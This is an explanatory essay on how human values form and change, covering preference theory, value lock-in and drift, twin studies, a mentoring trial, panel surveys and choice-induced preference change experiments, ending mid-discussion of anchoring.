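# How human values form, whether they can be modelled, and the risk of fixing present values for future generations

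## Preferences, values and what it means to lock them in

Human values are people's lasting views of what matters, such as honesty, piety, loyalty to family or the welfare of animals. People learn them from parents, schools, religions and friends, and work some out for themselves. A society's values shift as its members change their minds and as younger people replace older ones. Psychologists and sociologists study how values form and change. Economists, decision theorists and computer scientists build mathematical models of what people want and try to infer it from what they do. Philosophers and, more recently, researchers on the long-term future ask whether the values of one period could become permanent and whether that would be good. These fields use the same words in different senses, which causes some of their disagreements.

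### Preferences and utility

A preference is a person's ranking of one alternative against another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes it as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to somebody, compares one thing with another, and concerns value rather than fact. Suppose Ana can live in a city (C), a town (T) or a village (V). She strictly prefers the city to the town, written C ≻ T, if she considers the city better. She is indifferent between the town and the village, written T ∼ V, if she considers them equally good. Her preference relation is the set of all such comparisons over her options.

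Economists usually add two conditions. Completeness requires that for any two options, Ana either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity requires that if she ranks the city at least as high as the town, and the town at least as high as the village, she also ranks the city at least as high as the village. If her preferences over the three options meet both conditions, a utility function can represent them. This is a rule u that gives each option a number, so that u(X) is greater than u(Y) exactly when she prefers X to Y. For C ≻ T ≻ V, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 work, and so do 100, 2 and 1, because only the order matters. Assigning 3 to the city and 1 to the village therefore doesn't mean that Ana likes the city three times as much. If she preferred the city to the town, the town to the village and the village to the city, no numbers would work, because u(C) would have to be greater than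 itself.

Measuring how strongly she prefers one place to another takes more information. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, obtained it from preferences between lotteries. If u(V) = 0, u(C) = 1 and Ana is indifferent between the town for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the city and a 30% chance of the village, then u(T) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Moving from village to town therefore raises her utility by 0.7, more than twice the 0.3 gained by moving from town to city. The values 0 and 1 are arbitrary, and any other pair with u(C) > u(V) would give the same ratio between the two gains.

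Real people violate both conditions. Someone may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids of Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. In some such cases, the person already has a ranking and would discover it by reflecting. In others, reflection could lead to any of several rankings, and in still others nothing would settle the question. When reflection could lead to several rankings, the person has no single set of preferences for anyone to predict or preserve.

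Transitivity fails in a well-known example with a thousand cups of coffee, each containing one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker who cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups is indifferent between them, but prefers the unsweetened cup to the sweetest. Defenders of transitivity reply that people with circular strict preferences can lose money. Suppose a stamp collector prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for each swap to a stamp she prefers. She can trade A for C, C for B and B for A, which leaves her with the stamp she started with and 30 cents poorer. This gives a rational person a reason to avoid circular preferences, but it is not evidence that people do avoid them.

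### Values, and what lies underneath a preference

Values are broader than preferences. Ana may prefer the city because she values her independence, and the same value may also explain her choice of job and how she votes. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* draws a similar distinction, which goes back to the philosopher Philip Pettit. A person who prefers a pink living room to a grey one ranks two particular states of affairs, whereas a person who prefers pink to grey ranks properties that many things might have. Values resemble the second kind of preference, except that they last and the person thinks they matter. They also need not serve the person's own interests. As Amartya Sen pointed out, people often choose out of commitment to a tradition or a moral idea, and may do so at their own expense.

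People's values can change in content, or people can keep the same values and rank them differently. IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity, counts both as value change, at every scale from one person's lifetime to shifts between generations. A voter who still cares about both liberty and security but now puts security first has changed her values by this definition.

People often change what they choose without changing their values. A patient with migraine, for example, might believe that drug A relieves 60% of attacks and drug B relieves 50%. If relief has a utility of 1 and no relief has a utility of 0, the expected utility of each drug (the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probability) is 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, so she takes A. If she then reads a trial that convinces her that B relieves 70% of attacks, she switches to B. Her preference between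 the drugs has reversed because her belief about B has changed, but she values relief as much as before.

A musician might spend her twenties wanting fame for its own sake and find at forty that she no longer cares. She has lost a fundamental preference, one that does not rest on other preferences plus beliefs about facts. The change did not come from learning that fame is rarer or less pleasant than she thought. If she had wanted fame only for the money and then learned that it pays badly, her case would be like the patient's.

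The line is harder to draw from outside than these examples suggest. Information can cause a fundamental change without being a reason for it. The musician may have stopped caring about fame after hearing that a close friend had died, though the death has no bearing on the merits of fame. The philosopher Richard Brandt described a rich man who grew up poor and still has an aversion to luxury goods, and thought the man could overcome it by reminding himself that his situation had changed. That should work if the aversion rests on a belief that spending will ruin him. If it no longer depends on that belief, he can agree that he is rich and still dislike luxury without being obviously irrational. His purchases would look the same in both cases. Some economists have gone further, treating underlying tastes as fixed and attributing all apparent changes of taste to changes in information, prices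 or income.

Fundamental preferences and values overlap but are not the same. A preference for chocolate over strawberry may be fundamental, but it is hardly a value. A value can also depend partly on a belief. Someone may value honesty partly because she believes it holds communities together, and evidence against that belief could weaken the value.

### Are preferences in the mind or in the choices?

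The contrast between the patient and the musician makes sense only if something underlies their choices. Most philosophers take preferences to be mental states that normally guide what a person does. The behavioural view, which comes from economics, treats them as a summary of the choices themselves. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice, in order to drop "the last vestiges of the utility analysis". On this approach, known as revealed preference theory, Ana's preference for the city over the town consists in her choosing the city when she could have had the town. Her choices must also be consistent, so she may not pick the town from any other set of options that includes both. The approach is practical for economists because they often have only prices and purchases to work with.

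The mental view is stronger on at least two points. Choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, so the patient's switch of drugs, taken alone, is equally good evidence for a change in her beliefs about the drugs as for a change in what she wants from them. People also have preferences about things nobody can choose, such as winning a lottery rather than losing it. Inferring preferences from choices is also difficult because the same option can mean different things depending on what else is offered. A polite guest who is offered the last apple or nothing takes nothing. If she is offered the apple, an orange or nothing, she takes the apple, because it is no longer the last piece of fruit. Her choices reverse the order of apple and nothing, although her liking for fruit and her dislike of taking the last piece have not changed.

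Philosophers still dispute how much of the behavioural view can be defended. Daniel Hausman, in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2024), argues that preferences are overall judgements of what is better and that revealed preference theory is "completely untenable". Lukas Beck, in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, also argues that recent philosophical defences of the theory fail. Erik Angner, in *What Preferences Really Are* (2018), argues instead that economics does not need the kind of explicit definition Hausman seeks. Functionalists take an intermediate position, holding that a preference is whatever plays the right role in the best theory of behaviour.

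Whether behaviour reveals values may not matter much for predicting next month's coffee sales, but it matters a good deal for judging whether values have become permanent. A population that obeys a censor for a century behaves consistently, yet may privately hold values quite unlike the official ones. Anyone who infers values directly from behaviour will miss the difference.

### Lock-in, stability and drift

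Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values governs a society and can no longer be changed, or only with great difficulty. Describing a particular case requires knowing which values are fixed, how long they last and how hard they are to reverse. Sources differ on these points, so Confucianism counts as lock-in under some definitions but not others. Jeroen Willems's video *What is value lock-in?* (2022) calls its success a great example of lock-in, because it won against its rivals and Chinese dynasties embraced it until 1912. *Value lock-in*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, uses a stricter definition, in which the values that determine the long-term future "can no longer be altered". Confucianism doesn't meet that standard despite lasting very long, since the communist government later suppressed it and it is now reviving.

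*AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, Forethought, 2023) defines value lock-in in terms of probability. Global values are locked in at a given time if, before it, powerful actors might end up with many different values, but afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. The paper applies the term to periods of at least millions of years. The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier described lock-in in terms of key aspects of a civilisation's future that are "almost impossible to change", which raises the question of who would have to be unable to change them. The probabilistic definition avoids that question. It also covers rulers who could change their minds but never will, a case that William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) treats as central. However, *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges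 that its definition does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze one's current best guess from the settled view of a thoughtful society that remains open to argument. That difference matters ethically, which is why we should ask separately how long values will last and whether they could still be changed.

People may also try to lock in a procedure and leave its results open. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider institutions that would be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. A constitution of this kind would require later people to keep voting but let them vote for nearly anything else.

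Whether a value is locked in depends on what would happen if many people came to want something else, not only on how long it has lasted. Formation Research's *What is lock-in?* starts from a very wide definition, any feature of the world that is stable for a long time, which includes the Great Wall of China and the pyramids. This is too wide for values. Parents have probably approved of caring for children in every known society, but the approval persists because each generation goes on sharing it. Historical cases can be difficult to classify because often not many people have come to want something else. A long-lived institution does not guarantee long-lived values either. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson observes that firms, clubs, cities and nations can persist more or less indefinitely yet often change their values greatly.

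Value drift is gradual change in values that nobody decided on and that earlier people might reject. The *Value Drift* entry on the discussion site LessWrong also stresses changes that nobody originally intended. A young doctor's values have drifted if she starts out angry about long waiting times and, after ten years on the wards, no longer notices them. If she had weighed the evidence and concluded that the waits did little harm, that would be a change of belief. In practice, the two kinds of change happen together. In *A model of value drift*, a formal treatment of decisions across generations, later people know more about the world but also want different things. A decision left to them is therefore better informed but less in line with what the earlier people want.

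The more an institution protects its values against drift, the less open it is to correcting them. Finnveden and his co-authors discuss an extreme safeguard in which an institution prevents all reasoning that could plausibly shift its values, and so halts progress in philosophy. An institution could go further and stop technological and social progress, to avoid any situation in which its original values give no clear answer.

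### The argument that connects the three parts

Values are products of circumstances that can change, and no model captures those values fully. A generation that locks in its present values may therefore lock in some that are accidental or mistaken, and leave later generations without the means to correct them.

The claim that values depend on circumstances is empirical, and it is still an open question how much they do. *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, an essay on how people arrive at their considered values, extends the claim even to professional philosophers. Ethical disputes rarely end in agreement, so philosophers' positions probably also depend partly on chance, although the least coherent ideas tend to be abandoned.

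The claim about models is partly empirical and partly mathematical. It matters to the argument because a complete account of a society's values would include how its members would revise them on learning more. A generation with such an account could try to preserve that method of revision instead of its current conclusions. It would then be aiming at what philosophers call extrapolated values, the values that people would hold after better information and reflection. Without such an account, it would preserve an approximation of what people happen to think now.

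Calling a value an accident is also different from calling it a mistake. The first is a historical claim that people would have held another value if events had gone differently, while the second is a moral claim, or at least a claim that the value's holders would reject it after reflection. A woman who learned from her parents that cruelty is wrong might have believed otherwise with different parents, but cruelty may still be wrong. Formation Research uses slavery to illustrate the worry about lock-in: locking in its acceptance would have been terrible, and some of today's values may look as bad to later generations, though the comparison doesn't show which ones.

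Whether people could hold values in place for centuries or longer is an empirical question about institutions and technology. The moral question is whether they would be wrong to do so, which depends on what living people owe future generations and on how the danger of fixing bad values compares with the danger of losing good ones. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it might be good to enshrine some basic human rights for a very long time, and that some stability may be needed to keep bad values from ever becoming permanent. Someone could accept every empirical step in the argument and still want to fix a few values for future generations.

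## How people acquire values, and how far adults change

Children have value priorities before adolescence, the stage at which many theories once placed the formation of values. In *Genetic and environmental influences on girls' and boys' gender-typed and gender-neutral values*, Knafo and Spinath used a questionnaire to measure the values of 271 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11. In *Values in Middle Childhood*, Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam studied 174 pairs of seven-year-old twins in Israel. By that age, children have spent years with their parents and also carry their genes, so either could explain any resemblance between their values and their parents' values.

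### Genes and families

Researchers try to separate the two by comparing identical twins, who share nearly all their DNA, with fraternal twins, who share about half of what varies between people. Both kinds usually grow up together, so if identical twins are more alike, the method attributes the extra likeness to genes. *Why children differ in motivation to learn*, a study of over 13,000 twins, gives the usual formulas. If r(I) is the correlation between identical twins on some trait and r(F) the correlation between fraternal twins, then:

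A = 2 × (r(I) − r(F))

C = r(I) − A

E = 1 − r(I)

A is heritability, the share of the differences between people that is associated with genetic differences. C is the shared environment, whatever makes the twins alike other than their genes, such as home and school. E covers everything else, including different friends, unequal treatment by parents and measurement error.

*Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) cites earlier twin correlations for two political attitudes. For right-wing authoritarianism, a preference for collective security and established convention, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.60, which give A = 0.56, C = 0.32 and E = 0.12. For social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups ranking above others, they were 0.66 and 0.62, which give A = 0.08, C = 0.58 and E = 0.34.

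The formulas assume that parents pair up at random, but the twins' parents correlated at 0.45 on authoritarianism. Couples who think alike are also somewhat alike in the relevant genes, so their fraternal twins share more than half of those genes, and the formulas wrongly count the extra similarity as an effect of shared environment. When the researchers corrected for this, the estimated effect of shared environment shrank for both attitudes. Most of the remaining effect was specific to the twins' own generation, which suggests it came from common friends more than from parents.

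Findings on values in general are similar. *Beyond culture and the family*, a review of all published twin studies of values, reports that identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins on most values in most studies. The blog post *All in the genes dba All in the family* (2017) reproduces the abstract of a study of 399 twin pairs aged 7 to 11 and their biological parents. In that study, shared genes accounted for most of the similarity between parents and children, and the largest source of differences was environment that family members do not share. Personality researchers had found the same pattern much earlier. *Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics* credits John Loehlin and Robert Nichols with discovering that environment matters a great deal for personality but does little to make twins in the same family alike.

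Parents do have some influence. Kandler and colleagues analysed 1,440 German families with twins aged about 15, 21 or 27, and added data from parents and other siblings. They found that parents influenced their children's authoritarianism by non-genetic means as well as through genes, but that the non-genetic influence on social dominance was negligible. The influence of genes did not increase significantly between 15 and 27, although they had expected it to as young people leave home and choose their own surroundings. Their questionnaires had only four items per attitude and modest reliability, so part of the variation attributed to each person's own environment is probably measurement error.

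*The winding roads to adulthood*, a study of twins in early adulthood, puts the heritability of environmental concern at 53%. This means that genetic differences account for 53% of the variation in concern within one population, under the conditions its members live in. It does not measure how much of any one person's concern comes from genes, or limit how much education could change it. If every school began teaching environmental concern equally well, the whole population could become more concerned while heritability stayed the same. If the schools had previously differed in how well they taught it, heritability would rise, because a non-genetic source of difference would have gone.

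Values can be highly heritable and still change quickly. In 1972, over 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the long-running General Social Survey dropped the question. Genes cannot have changed enough in that time to explain the shift.

Twin studies also don't explain differences between countries. The twins in a sample normally live under the same laws and in the same national culture, so these influences hardly show up as differences between them. Røysamb, Moffitt and colleagues (2023) make this point about happiness in *Worldwide Well-Being*, and it should hold for values too. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear*, an essay by a critic of these methods, raises the more basic objection that culture that parents hand down can produce the same pattern of family resemblance as genes. Separating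 the two may require data on adopted or fostered children.

### A trial of mentoring

Twin studies describe the influences that already exist in a population, so finding out what happens when a child's surroundings change takes an experiment. Kosse, Deckers and colleagues ran one in Bonn and Cologne, reported in *The Formation of Prosociality* (2018). They wrote to families with children aged about seven to nine and recruited 590 that had a low income, a single parent or no parent with a qualification for university. They offered a mentor to 212 of these families, chosen at random, and used the other 378 as a control group. They also recruited 122 better-off families for comparison.

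The mentors were volunteers, mostly university students, from an established programme called Balu und Du. A mentor and child typically spent one afternoon a week together, cooking, visiting a museum or just talking. The programme lasts up to a year. The average pair stayed together for 9.3 months and met about 23 times, for roughly 92 hours in all. About a quarter of the children in the treatment group never got a mentor, usually for practical reasons. The researchers kept them in that group because dropping them could have made the two groups less comparable.

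The outcome was prosociality, a disposition to help and trust others, which the researchers measured in three ways:

- For altruism, children divided tokens between themselves and another child in three games. The tokens bought real toys, and the other children really received their share.
- For trust, children said how far they agreed with three statements, such as that one can rely on people one does not know well.
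- For everyday behaviour, mothers rated their child on five statements about sharing, kindness and helping.

The researchers put the three scores on a common scale and averaged them. After the programme, children in the treatment group scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the control group. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move a child from the middle of the control group to about its 61st percentile. Children from better-off families had scored 0.23 standard deviations above the control group, so the programme closed the gap. Two years later, the treatment group was still ahead by 0.22 standard deviations. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of evaluated programmes, classes this lasting effect as statistically significant but small, though it is large for a programme that provided 92 hours of company.

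The mentors scored more than a standard deviation higher on prosociality than the mothers in the low-income group, and the programme helped most where the mother's score was low. Mentors and mothers hardly differed in patience or willingness to take risks, and the children did not change in either. These results fit the idea that children copy adults they are close to. Kosse and colleagues estimated that contact with a more prosocial adult explained about 40% of the effect and more intensive joint activities another 20%. These estimates are less certain than the main result because the researchers did not randomly vary the two factors separately.

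The trial also has limits as evidence about values. Trust is largely a belief about how other people behave, and a child who has met a reliable stranger has some reason to revise it. The improvement in altruism is closer to a change in values. The rise in mothers' ratings of everyday behaviour could have been due to chance. All the families had volunteered, though weighting the sample to resemble the German population made little difference to the results. The children were around eleven at the last interviews, so the trial does not show whether the effect lasts into adulthood.

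### Do adults change their minds for good?

Adults often give a different answer when an interviewer repeats a question two years later. Some have changed their minds, while others were having a bad day, misunderstood the question or never had much of an opinion. Researchers need at least three interviews to begin to distinguish these cases.

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compare two accounts of why people's survey answers change. Under what they call active updating, a person who changes her answer keeps the new one until something else changes it. Under the settled disposition account, her attitude is fixed by early adulthood, and her answers vary only temporarily around it. Suppose she rates her agreement with a statement at 1 in 2006 and 3 in 2008. Active updating predicts 3 again in 2010, because only the latest answer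 matters. The settled disposition account predicts 2, the average, because both answers are equally good evidence of her underlying attitude.

Their equation combines both predictions:

E(y₃) = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁

Here y₁ and y₂ are a person's first two answers and E(y₃) is the expected third. The constant α captures any general shift, and β measures how well the earlier answers predict the last one. The two accounts predict different values of the weight φ. If φ is 0.5, both earlier answers count equally, as they should for a settled disposition. As φ rises towards 1, the older answer counts for less and the evidence for updating gets stronger. With α = 0, β = 1 and φ = 0.6, the woman's expected answer in 2010 is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2, much closer to the settled prediction than to the updating one.

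Kiley and Vaisey fitted the equation to 183 items on attitudes, beliefs and habits from the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same people three times over four years between 2006 and 2014. They found no evidence of updating for 75 items, about 40%, and for most of the rest φ was only slightly above 0.5. One of the higher values, 0.62, was for a question about whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. On that question, 257 of 2,259 respondents switched sides between the first two interviews. If every switch had been temporary, about half of them, or 129 people, should have repeated their second answer at the third interview. The actual number was 147, an excess of 18 people, or less than 1% of the sample.

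The lasting change the researchers found was sometimes concentrated among the young. Evidence of updating disappeared after age 30 on whether people can be trusted and on whether respondents called themselves liberal or conservative. But most items that showed updating had no consistent age pattern, and older people updated more on eight items, including whether ageing parents should live with their children. Perhaps few people think hard about that question until it concerns them.

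Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, reanalysed the same data with a method that uses all three answers instead of just predicting the last. They analysed each group of respondents separately, which gave 536 combinations of item and panel. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of these and active updating in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. Only three items, none of them a value, favoured updating in every panel: reading a newspaper, going to bars and having a gun at home. The result for gun ownership is reassuring about the method, because a gun stays in the home until somebody gets rid of it.

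Both studies have the same weaknesses. Random error in the answers looks like temporary change and pushes φ towards 0.5. If everybody moves in the same direction by the same amount, the movement appears in α, not φ. Four years is also a short time. "Settled" means only that the attitude was in place before the first interview, so a woman of sixty might have acquired it at any point in four decades of adult life.

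The sociologist Philipp Lersch used longer records in *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), which draws on 428 measures from six surveys in five countries. Some of the surveys followed people for more than thirty years. A model that let each person drift steadily in one direction fitted best for 297 of the measures, while a model of settled dispositions fitted best for 112. Lersch concluded that people change persistently as they move through life, but the changes were small, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. At that rate, someone who kept moving in one direction for fifty years would change by about a third of a standard deviation.

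Lersch linked these changes to new roles and surroundings but did not measure the effects of particular events. In *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations*, Keskintürk (2024) measured such effects on 40 political attitudes in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. He compared people who married, had a first child, separated or lost a spouse, started work, lost a job or retired with similar people who had not. The median effect was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Starting work was the main exception, shifting some views on immigration by 0.08 to 0.10. These data give little support to the common belief that marriage makes people conservative, though such events may have more effect on values outside politics.

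Part of the disagreement comes from asking whether people change at all, because with enough respondents and years the answer is almost always yes. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* (Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, 2023) instead measures how much they change. For 609 items from seven surveys, it sets aside short-term fluctuation and calculates how much of the remaining variation comes from lasting change within people during the survey, rather than stable differences between people. If stable differences make up 60% of all variation and lasting change 6%, the result is 6/66, or about 9%. The median across items was 9.4%, and no item exceeded 26%. The items with the most change concerned things like confidence in particular leaders, life satisfaction and personal finances. Items on religious identity, gender roles and civil liberties,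 which are nearer to values, changed least.

Stable differences include the effects of everything that happened to people before the survey began, which for many respondents includes much of adulthood, so this doesn't show that childhood accounts for the other 90%. The studies do agree that lasting change in adults is common but usually small.

### How a society can change when few adults do

A society's average values can shift quickly even if nobody changes their mind, because its membership changes. Demographers call this cohort replacement. The table shows support for some reform in a hypothetical country with six equally large adult age groups, where people enter the adult population at 20 and leave it at 80. Nobody changes sides, so each group's level of support stays the same as it ages, and the newcomers in both later decades start at 90%.

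| Age | Now | In 10 years | In 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| 30–39 | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| 40–49 | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| 50–59 | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| 60–69 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| 70–79 | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| All adults | 45% | 57% | 68% |

A minority view can become the view of two-thirds of adults in twenty years as new adults replace older ones. If a sixth of adults are replaced in the first decade, and 90% of the newcomers hold the view compared with 20% of those they replace, the share of adults who hold it rises by about 12 percentage points (1/6 × (90 − 20)). To keep a society's values fixed, or to change them, the upbringing of the young would matter more than persuading adults.

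By the same arithmetic, population replacement alone could raise support for a reform by at most 17 points in a decade, or 13 in eight years, even if everyone who left the population opposed it and everyone who joined supported it. In the General Social Survey, support for same-sex marriage rose from about 35% in 2006 to about 56% in 2014. Replacement alone cannot explain a rise of about 21 points in eight years, so many adults must have changed their minds.

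The panel data support this, as all six of Kiley and Vaisey's items on gay rights showed active updating, and same-sex marriage had one of the strongest results in its category. They offer the prominence of the issue and the changes of position by political leaders in those years, including President Obama, as possible explanations, but their data cannot show which of these mattered or how much. Opinion on legalising marijuana also moved fast, but they found only weak updating and attributed the change to cohort replacement. I put less weight on that contrast than they do, because their equation cannot detect a shift that everyone makes together, and their second study found updating on marijuana in at least one panel.

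### Security in youth, and divided Germany

In *The Silent Revolution* (1977), the political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that people value most what was scarce when they were young, and largely keep those priorities as adults. Those who grew up with war or poverty should therefore put order and economic stability first, while those who grew up in security should care more about free speech, self-expression and having a say. On this theory, prosperity would change a society's values only after a delay, as generations raised in security replaced the others.

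Inglehart tested this by asking people to choose between four national goals: keeping order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government and protecting free speech. In Western Europe in the early 1970s, older people strongly favoured the first two, while people born after the Second World War favoured them much less. Later surveys showed the younger generations largely keeping their priorities as they grew older, which suggests the difference was not simply a matter of age.

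Critics doubted that security in youth was the reason. One of the four goals is about prices, so answers shift when inflation does, whatever people's childhoods were like. Raymond Duch and Michael Taylor, in *Postmaterialism and the Economic Condition* (1993), argued that education and the state of the economy at the time of the survey explain the answers better than conditions in youth. Surveys also can't fully separate the effects of generation, period and ageing without a further assumption, because a person's year of birth equals the year of the survey minus their age.

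Divided Germany offers a test of whether political systems shape values, because the border placed people with a common history under different systems for four decades. *Good-bye Lenin (or Not?)* (2007), by Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln, used surveys from 1997 and 2002 that asked whether the state or private individuals should provide financial security for groups such as the unemployed, the sick and the old. East Germans favoured the state more than West Germans did, even after adjustment for income and other economic circumstances. The difference was largest among older people, who had lived longest under communism. These preferences look endogenous, meaning that the institutions themselves had shaped them.

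The gap was also closing, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that it would disappear within one or two generations. They attributed only about a third of the convergence to generational replacement and the rest to individuals changing their views. That is more adult change than the American panels suggest, perhaps because East Germans had seen their whole economic and political system replaced, a change few people experience during a four-year survey. Some may have changed their beliefs about how well markets and states work while still wanting the same security as before.

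Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann questioned the experiment in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (2020), showing that the two regions already differed in many social and economic respects before the Second World War, and that the war and the occupying powers then affected them differently. About a fifth of the East's population also left for the West before the Wall went up in 1961, and the people who left differed from those who stayed. Some of the later gap in attitudes may therefore predate communism or reflect who stayed. These objections make the size of communism's effect uncertain, but they do less to explain why the gap was widest among people who had lived under communism longest.

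## Experiments on how choice and persuasion alter preferences

Surveys that follow adults for years rarely show why a person's views changed. Psychologists have therefore tried to change preferences in the laboratory by having people make a choice, name a price, defend an opinion or argue with a chatbot. Many of these experiments last under an hour and concern posters, snacks or unpleasant noises, so drawing conclusions about values from them requires care.

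### Liking what one has chosen

In 1956, the psychologist Jack Brehm asked people to rate a set of products, let them choose between two they had rated about equally, and then had them rate the products again. Ratings of the chosen product tended to rise and ratings of the rejected one to fall. Psychologists call this the spreading of alternatives, and they call the three-step procedure the free-choice paradigm. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, as Izuma and Murayama describe in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (2013). On this account, rejecting a toaster one likes creates an unpleasant inconsistency, which people reduce by liking the toaster less. Adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to what they can get, may have a similar origin.

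More than fifty years later, Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that the ratings could spread apart even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose that on a 10-point scale Ana's true liking is 5.5 for one poster and 4.5 for another, but her ratings are noisy and she first gives both a 5. She then chooses the one she likes more. The best forecast of her second ratings is 5.5 and 4.5, because the errors that made the posters look equal will probably not recur. On average, the chosen poster therefore rises by half a point and the rejected one falls by half a point, a spread of 1, although her preferences haven't changed. If people like her choose the poster they prefer only 80% of the time, the average spread is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. It disappears only if they choose at random.

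Brehm and others also compared choosers with a control group that rated the items twice without choosing. This did not solve the problem, because researchers usually dropped the choosers, about a quarter of them, who had picked the item they first ranked lower. Those people's second rankings were the most likely to move the "wrong" way, and similar people remained in the control group.

Chen and Risen found a related mistake in an experiment by Egan, Santos and Bloom. Four-year-olds chose between two stickers, A and B, that they had seemed to like equally. Those who took A then chose between B and a third sticker, C. Only 37% picked B, which looked like evidence that rejecting B had made them like it less. But a child with even slight preferences could rank the three stickers in six possible orders, and only ABC, ACB and CAB fit the choice of A over B. C ranks above B in two of those three,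 so children whose preferences never changed would pick B about a third of the time.

Izuma and Murayama ran the standard experiment on simulated people whose true preferences never changed. The ratings still spread, and more so after hard choices than easy ones, a pattern researchers had long regarded as a sign of dissonance. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, later showed that the general theorem behind Chen and Risen's objection is incorrect as stated, though part of it can be saved. Ana's case doesn't depend on the full theorem, and Chen and Risen had also produced the artefact with real people.

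### What remains without the artefact

Chen and Risen asked 80 students to rank fifteen art prints twice and to choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half made this choice between the two rankings, and half made it after the second, too late to affect either ranking. Among students who chose last, the print they later chose gained an average of 1.75 places on the other one between the two rankings. Among those who chose between rankings, the gain was 2.20 places, and the difference between the groups could easily be chance. They then ran a second experiment with 100 students, who knew they would receive the print they chose. The gain was 0.94 places for those who chose last and 1.94 for those who chose between rankings, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

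Another solution is to have people choose without seeing the options. Tali Sharot and colleagues told people that two holiday destinations would flash on a screen too briefly to read, and asked them to pick one. The screen instead showed strings of nonsense letters for two thousandths of a second. Afterwards, people raised their ratings of the destinations they believed they had picked, but not of those a computer had picked for them. Their picks did not reflect their existing tastes, so the artefact cannot explain the rise.

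Izuma and Murayama combined four studies that properly corrected for the problem and estimated an effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier meta-analysis of uncorrected studies. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies covering 2,191 people and estimated the effect at 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.32 to 0.49. They found no sign that journals' preference for positive results had produced the effect. Choosing something seems to make people like it more, though by less than psychologists believed for half a century.

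Lee and Pezzulo (2026), in *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, propose that much of the change occurs while people are still deciding, so it may have little to do with discomfort. Someone might rate a chocolate bar and an orange equally highly because both taste good. When she has to choose between them, taste doesn't settle it, so she thinks about her health and takes the orange. She may then rate the orange higher because health is still on her mind. If this is what happens, the hard choice made her apply an existing concern for health to snacks and did not give her a new value. This proposal cannot explain Sharot's experiment, however, because nonsense letters give people nothing to deliberate about.

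Uninformative choices also had no visible effect on preferences when people had money at stake and knew exactly what they were choosing. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) used lotteries such as a 32% chance of £4.70 and otherwise £1.50. Participants first chose between this lottery and one that was plainly worse or better, such as the same prizes with a 27% or 37% chance of the larger. This let the researchers randomly assign people to choose or reject the original lottery without deceiving anybody. Participants then chose between the original and a new lottery that was neither plainly better nor plainly worse. Among the 586 people analysed, those who had earlier chosen the original lotteries picked them 6.05 times out of 8 on average, and those who had rejected them picked them 6.02 times. This result counts against the idea that people come to like whatever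 they have picked, but it is little evidence about hard choices, since an obvious choice needs no justifying.

Few of these experiments concern anything that people think matters much. Dissonance researchers have come closer to studying values by asking people to write essays against their own opinions. Dissonance theory predicts that the writers' opinions will move towards the essay's position, especially if they felt free to refuse. In *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance*, Vaidis and colleagues found no clear difference between writers who felt free to refuse and writers who did not. *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, a reanalysis of their data, argues that the laboratory settings or changes since the original studies may explain this result. Until researchers settle that question, it would be rash to extend the results for posters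 and holidays to moral or political commitments.

### Prices that follow from an arbitrary number

People may not have a precise preference until somebody asks for one. For *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students said whether they would buy each product for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, which are effectively random, and then stated the most they would pay. The answers could lead to a real purchase. Students with digits in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet over 95% of the students offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball.

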